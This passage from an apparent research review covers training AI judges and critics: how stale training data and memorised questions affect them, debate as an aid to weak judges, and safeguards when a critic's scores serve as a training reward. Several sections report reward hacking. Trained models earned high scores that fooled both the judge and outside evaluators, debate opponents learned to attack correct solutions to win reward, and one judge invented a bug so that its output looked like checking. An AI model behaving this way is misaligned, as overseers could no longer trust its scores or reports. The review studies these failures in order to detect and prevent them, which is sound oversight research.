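These drops alone don't show that a judge's training is out of date, although Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that trained judges aren't ready for newer models. The untrained base models in the table also did worse on the stronger models' answers. On mathematics, the nine trained judges lost 3.6 points on average and the three untrained models lost 3.5. Both groups of answers were to the same questions, so the stronger models' answers seem to be harder for trained and untrained models alike to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler.

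Retraining provides better evidence. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers instead of the weaker models' were more accurate on the stronger models' answers in every case. On mathematics the gain averaged 4.1 points and was largest, at 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges benefit more. But in their raw scores, Mistral-24B gained only 4.4 points with DPO, almost the same as Ministral-8B's 4.3.

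Still, a judge trained on old answers gets most of the accuracy gain that training on new answers would provide. For Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, training on old answers raised accuracy on new ones from 38.0% to 65.2%, and training on new answers would have raised it to 71.1%. The old answers provided 82% of that gain. For the other two base models, they provided 76% and 87%.

Retraining a judge on new answers did little harm to its performance on old ones. On mathematics, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A team can usually replace the old judge with the retrained one and doesn't need to keep the old one for earlier text.

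Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute than retraining from scratch. They took the DPO judges trained on the weaker models' answers and trained each for one more pass on the stronger models' answers. On the stronger models' answers to unseen mathematics problems, the update raised Mistral-24B's score from 65.4% to 66.1%, while training from scratch gave 69.7%. Ministral-8B didn't improve, and Llama-3.1-8B gained about half as much as it did from training from scratch. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the update largely removed the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the base models. A longer update might have worked better, since the judges trained from scratch went through their data three times.

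### Questions the judge has seen before

Nearly all the trained judges also did worse on new questions. Singh and colleagues compared two test sets, one with questions from training but freshly written answers, and one with new questions. On mathematics, 17 of 18 judges scored lower on the new questions. The largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, was for Mistral-24B trained on the stronger models' answers with the combined recipe.

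The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the new questions weren't much harder. Most of the larger drops must therefore come from training. A judge trained on several solutions to a problem may simply memorize the answer and check which new solution reaches it.

If the test had used familiar questions, Mistral-24B would have looked 10 points better than it is on new ones, enough to put it ahead of a general model that is actually more accurate. But a team that must judge many new answers to a fixed set of questions, such as an exam board marking thousands of answers to the same problem, can benefit from this effect by training on those questions.

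All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Nobody has run the same experiment on debates or on expert ratings of critiques, where there is no answer to remember. New questions might have a smaller effect there, but new authors could have a larger one, because critiques written by weak models may share patterns that later models' critiques lack.

### When to retrain and when to switch

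Singh and colleagues didn't compare their judges with a frontier model, so their results can't show when a team should stop training a judge and prompt a newer model instead. But the results do help in estimating how useful each option would be.

A better base model can matter more than newer data. Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B learned from the same answers. With the combined recipe, Mistral-24B trained on outdated answers scored 65.2% on the stronger models' answers, while Ministral-8B trained on current ones scored 60.9%. JudgePanel gained much less from a larger base: 0.9 points on RewardBench and 1.7 on RM-Bench when Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B. The team therefore has to test a new base, but it can reuse its old ratings, which are the expensive part of a critic.

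Choosing between the options requires a test set of recent arguments whose labels neither the critic nor the general model has seen. A small test set isn't enough to detect differences as small as those retraining produces. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of the cases. With 100 cases, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.2/100}$, or 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the average gain from retraining. With 500 cases, the standard error falls to 2 points, just enough to detect a difference of 4. An answer key provides 500 labels in almost no time, but experts working at the pace of LMCA's raters would need 42 to 125 hours to rate 500 critiques.

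The team should switch to the general model if it is more accurate on this test and the team can afford it. The general model is probably more accurate on philosophical arguments, since Opus 4.8 already ranked critiques better than the trained Qwen critic in most of the evidence, and general models have improved since.

If the general model is better but more expensive, the choice depends on how many scores the team needs. If the ratings and training cost $F$ and the critic saves $s$ per score, the critic pays for itself after $F/s$ scores. Experts would need 29 to 86 hours to rate the 343 critiques in a typical LMCA training set. If their time costs \$100 an hour and the general model costs 5 cents more per score, the team recovers the cost of the ratings alone after roughly 57,000 to 172,000 scores. A team that wants to rank a few hundred essays would do better to prompt a general model,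 while one that uses the scores to train other models could need that many scores within a few runs.

The critic also has to reach that number before the team replaces it. Prices for general models may fall, which reduces $s$, and a better general model may come out before the critic has paid for itself. Retraining on a new base model is much cheaper than the first attempt, because ratings the team already owns don't count towards $F$.

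If the critic is still the better choice, the team should retrain it when it has to score arguments by models much stronger than those in its training data. The team can first train a trial critic on a modest number of the stronger models' arguments and compare it with the current critic on the test set. A drop in the current critic's accuracy isn't enough reason to retrain by itself, because the new arguments may just be harder to judge. If the untrained base model's accuracy drops by as much, only the trial can show whether new training data would help.

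## Using the scores in a debate or as a training reward

A judge can score an answer with or without another model's review. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how much the review helps. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of it, the opponent, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also ran consultancies, in which the proposer defended its solution without an opponent. The judges had no training for this task, so the results suggest where a better judge would help.

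The main measure is macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct, and it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right answers. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 both when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B. Debate made no detectable difference when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B or when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 16.0% of all cases after consultancy and 8.7% after debate, but rejected right answers about equally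 often.

### When a judge gains from an opponent

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The opponent must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the answer, and the judge must check objections instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the opponent and the judge were about equally good at the task, so the opponent had little to add.

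A language model read the transcripts that ended in a correct verdict and noted whether the judge had checked for itself, with its own derivation or test. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 91% of these debates. gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

In one example of the judge checking a claim, the task was to construct a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without the debate, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the sample inputs and approved the solution. In the debate, the opponent pointed out that the smallest possible total for $n$ nodes is $2n-1$. The judge derived this minimum itself and built a new test, with three nodes and a total of 3, which the program failed.

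On another problem, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the opponent's good objection that the program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge replied, with 99% confidence, that the program treated 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case.

The evidence for the second part of the condition is weaker. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show whether a judge would resist a bad objection. No human checked the language model's labels, either. With the larger Qwen pair, a judge that always copied the opponent would have been right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the real judge. Elasky and colleagues later wrote that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the opponent much of the time. The real judge's recall in that pair was 0.875 when the opponent was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although part of the drop is because the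 opponent errs on harder questions. In all five pairings, the two parts of the condition either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the opponent's opening gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as they did after a full debate. A team that only needs a score can ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

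A better judge gains less from debate. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the answers, but stayed at 0.85 when it also saw the opponent's opening. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Some of the original advantage also came from a prompt that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. A simpler prompt improved the smaller judge's results when there was no opponent, and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points.

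This suggests that training a critic helps most when the critic works alone. If a strong opponent reviews every answer, the opponent's ability limits the results unless the critic learns to catch the opponent's mistakes.

### Accuracy and the extension to mathematics

In a comment on the post by Elasky and colleagues, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 may favour debate. Judges approve more answers after consultancy, and macro-F1 is lower when verdicts are lopsided, even if the judge is only guessing. For example, if half the answers are right, a judge that approves 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random gets about 0.40.

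This effect is small here. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge approved 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would differ by about 1 point in macro-F1, but the observed difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, though less than macro-F1 did.

The same post adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight, with the debaters named before the judge.

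| Task | Models | Answer alone | Consultancy | Opponent's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
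| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five pairings in which debate helped compared with consultancy, where the judge reads a one-sided defence. But on mathematics, consultancy made every judge worse than reading the answer alone. Compared with reading the answer alone, debate did not help gpt-oss on mathematics, and the opponent's opening added more than 3 points in only four of the eight pairings. A team that already has a critic should use the answer alone as its baseline, since it doesn't need to add a one-sided defence.

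### People and models as judges

All of those judges were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also tested 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

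People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate ($p = 0.028$) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The comparison is less certain than it looks, partly because the debate group happened to start lower, which left more people to correct. The percentages are also consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the final difference of 8.9 points a standard error of about 7.6 points.

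Debate had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief. Among these, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

The title therefore exaggerates the contrast. Without an assigned belief, the five proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, so they had less to correct than people did. They were still more accurate than people afterwards. A model told to hold a false belief may also keep defending it because it is following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have confused the models by telling them both to stay loyal to the belief and to be open to good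 arguments.

Panels improved accuracy more for human judges than for models. When several people voted, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% before reading a debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy; people were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring a consensus lowered it from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. A team that wants to combine critics should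 therefore try different base models before adding more copies of one.

### Training a judge to check

Neither study trained its judges, but a judge trained on ordinary debates may learn to copy the opponent, because the opponent is usually right. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, opponents objected to a correct solution in under 2% of logic cases and 3% to 11% of code cases. They approved a wrong solution more often, in 7% to 20% of cases.

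The training data should therefore include more wrong objections to sound answers and more wrong approvals of flawed ones, until the opponent's position barely helps predict the right verdict. The judge won't learn much from obviously bad objections. In a more useful example from the code debates, the opponent traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that updates a counter, and so concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. A judge can reject this objection only by redoing the trace. LMCA already has philosophical examples of this kind, such as the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique.

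A judge trained on such a mix will probably give too little weight to opponents in ordinary debates, where opponents are usually right. The team can correct this by calibrating the judge on a sample of ordinary debates, separately for cases where the opponent agrees and cases where it objects.

Rewarding a judge for text that looks like checking is risky. The original judge prompt required an independent test, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing a bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved. It is safer to reward correct verdicts on examples where copying doesn't work. On programming problems, a team could also run the judge's proposed test and reward the judge only if the test exposes a real failure. Both approaches need a judge that can write out its reasoning, because a single-pass critic has no room to trace a program.

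### The critic as a reward

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against their judge, and a calibrated judge's reward nearly matched an answer key in mathematics. Using a critic this way is risky because training raises the score, which is only an estimate of quality. If the critic gives a sound answer 0.8 and mistakenly gives a flawed one 0.9, training favours the flawed answer, and the next batch contains more like it. Even if the critic is right about 95% of ordinary answers, training can steer the model towards the kinds of answer the critic gets wrong. Critics can also lose accuracy when new models write the arguments, and training changes the model at every step.

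Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions, which have no answer key. In place of human judgment, they used scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge's scores to train small models, and used gpt-oss-120b's scores again to evaluate the results.

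With judges that scored directly, the small models eventually earned nearly perfect rewards, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a rubric for each instruction didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Ordinary tests of the judges did little to predict which would work as training rewards. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only the reasoning judge produced a model that gpt-oss-120b rated highly at the end of training. The Qwen critic trained on LMCA also scores without reasoning first, so its good ranking of existing critiques doesn't show that it would be safe as a reward.

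Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the models trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to earn high scores without doing the tasks well. Reasoning judges had appeared to prevent this because gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising with the reward, but the answers misled gpt-oss-120b as well as the judge. They also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate creative writing benchmark, where the small model ranked above several much stronger ones. A model can therefore learn to get undeserved high scores from evaluators that weren't used in its training.

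The judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which may have given them some of its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those examples, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave again fell as the reward rose. Its approval was therefore a poor test of the judges that had learned from it.

### Debate during training

An opponent could make a critic harder to exploit by pointing out faults the critic would miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the solver and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution alone. In the debate version, the same model also played an opponent that criticised the solution. If six of the judge's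 eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the opponent received 0.25.

The researchers used an answer key only to track results, not for training. With the judge alone, reward rose throughout, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the key less and less. With debate, the reliability of the verdicts held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

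| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The higher peak closes 45% of the gap to the answer key, but Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without an answer key, a team can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't stop training at that point.

Debate also gave the opponent a reason to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the opponent soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the opponent to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because attacking correct solutions brought more reward. A judge in these debates will therefore see many more wrong objections than ordinary transcripts contain, which is another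 reason to train it on such objections.

Rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped when the judge was very weak. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most accurate when the solver could answer the objection, and least accurate when there was no opponent. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage.

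Another experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. The opponent model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained with correct answers as labels. It learned slowly when the researchers instead rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or that its feedback was too noisy. Training the judge to recognise good objections might partly solve this problem, but they never updated it.

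The evidence is mixed on whether the opponent needs training too. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed opponent did no better than the judge alone. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result by selecting answers instead of training a model. When it selected the programming answers that a judge scored highest, the solver's win rate rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critique from an untrained opponent raised accuracy, and selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. But the experiments used only 28 questions, and selection may put too little pressure on the judge for a stronger opponent to matter.

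Selection is still a useful test before training. A team needs a pool of $N$ answers to each question, with the critic's scores and correct labels. Picking the best of $n$ random draws from the pool, with repeats allowed, selects the answer ranked $k$-th from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 answers, the top-scored one has a 2% chance of selection when $n = 1$, 18% when $n = 10$ and 33% when $n = 20$. The team can therefore calculate expected accuracy for every $n$ from the same pool. If accuracy falls as $n$ grows, the answers the critic scores highest are less accurate than those it scores lower, and it isn't ready to be used as a reward. Steady or rising accuracy is weaker evidence that the critic is ready, because training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

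### Safeguards during training

A separate, stronger evaluator gives some protection. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed the decline with judges that scored directly, but didn't reveal the problem with judges that reasoned. So if the evaluator's scores fall while the reward rises, the team should stop and investigate, but even if both rise, the answers may not be improving. The evaluator should not be a model that supplied the critic's training data, and people should also read a sample of the answers.

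Retraining the critic on fresh ratings can also keep it up to date as the model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected preferences between the latest model's answers, then retrained both the reward model and the answering model. The answering model exploited the reward less over the rounds but never stopped, and most of the benefit came in the first three. Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest data. Restarting the answering model from its original version each round was reliable, while models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from the exploitation they had already learned.

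These models were tiny by current standards, and the one that wrote the answers had at most 410 million parameters. A larger model simulated the human raters, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would notice answers written to please them.

The third safeguard is to track the gap between the critic's scores and the best available measure of quality. If there is an answer key, the team can hold it back and use it only for this, as Kenton and colleagues did. Otherwise, experts can rate a random sample of answers at regular intervals without seeing the critic's scores. If the critic's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during training while the experts' average stays at 0.5, the model has learned to raise its score without writing better answers. If the differences between individual scores and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 100 answers estimates the average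 gap with a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.2 in this example.

The team should also check whether the critic still ranks answers to the same question correctly, because the average can hide a decline in this ability. This matters especially for GRPO, which depends on that ranking. If the ranking gets worse or the gap widens, the team can go back to the last version that the experts rated well, add the newly rated answers to the critic's old training data, and retrain the critic before continuing.
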